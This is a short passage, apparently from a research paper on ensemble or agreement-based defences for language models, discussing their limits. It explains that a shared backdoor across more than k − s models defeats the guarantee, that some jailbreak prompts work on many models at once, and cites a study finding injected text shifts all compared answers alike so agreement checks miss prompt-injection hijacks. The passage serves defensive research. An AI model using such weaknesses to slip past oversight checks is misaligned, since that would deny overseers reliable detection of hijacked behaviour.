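The guarantee is also weak if the models share a flaw. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model) can defeat the method only if more than *k* − *s* of the models have it. But some prompts that bypass safety training work on many models at once.

Ordinary agreement checks can fail for a similar reason. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker's injected text can change all the compared answers in the same way, so the checks miss it (*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*).
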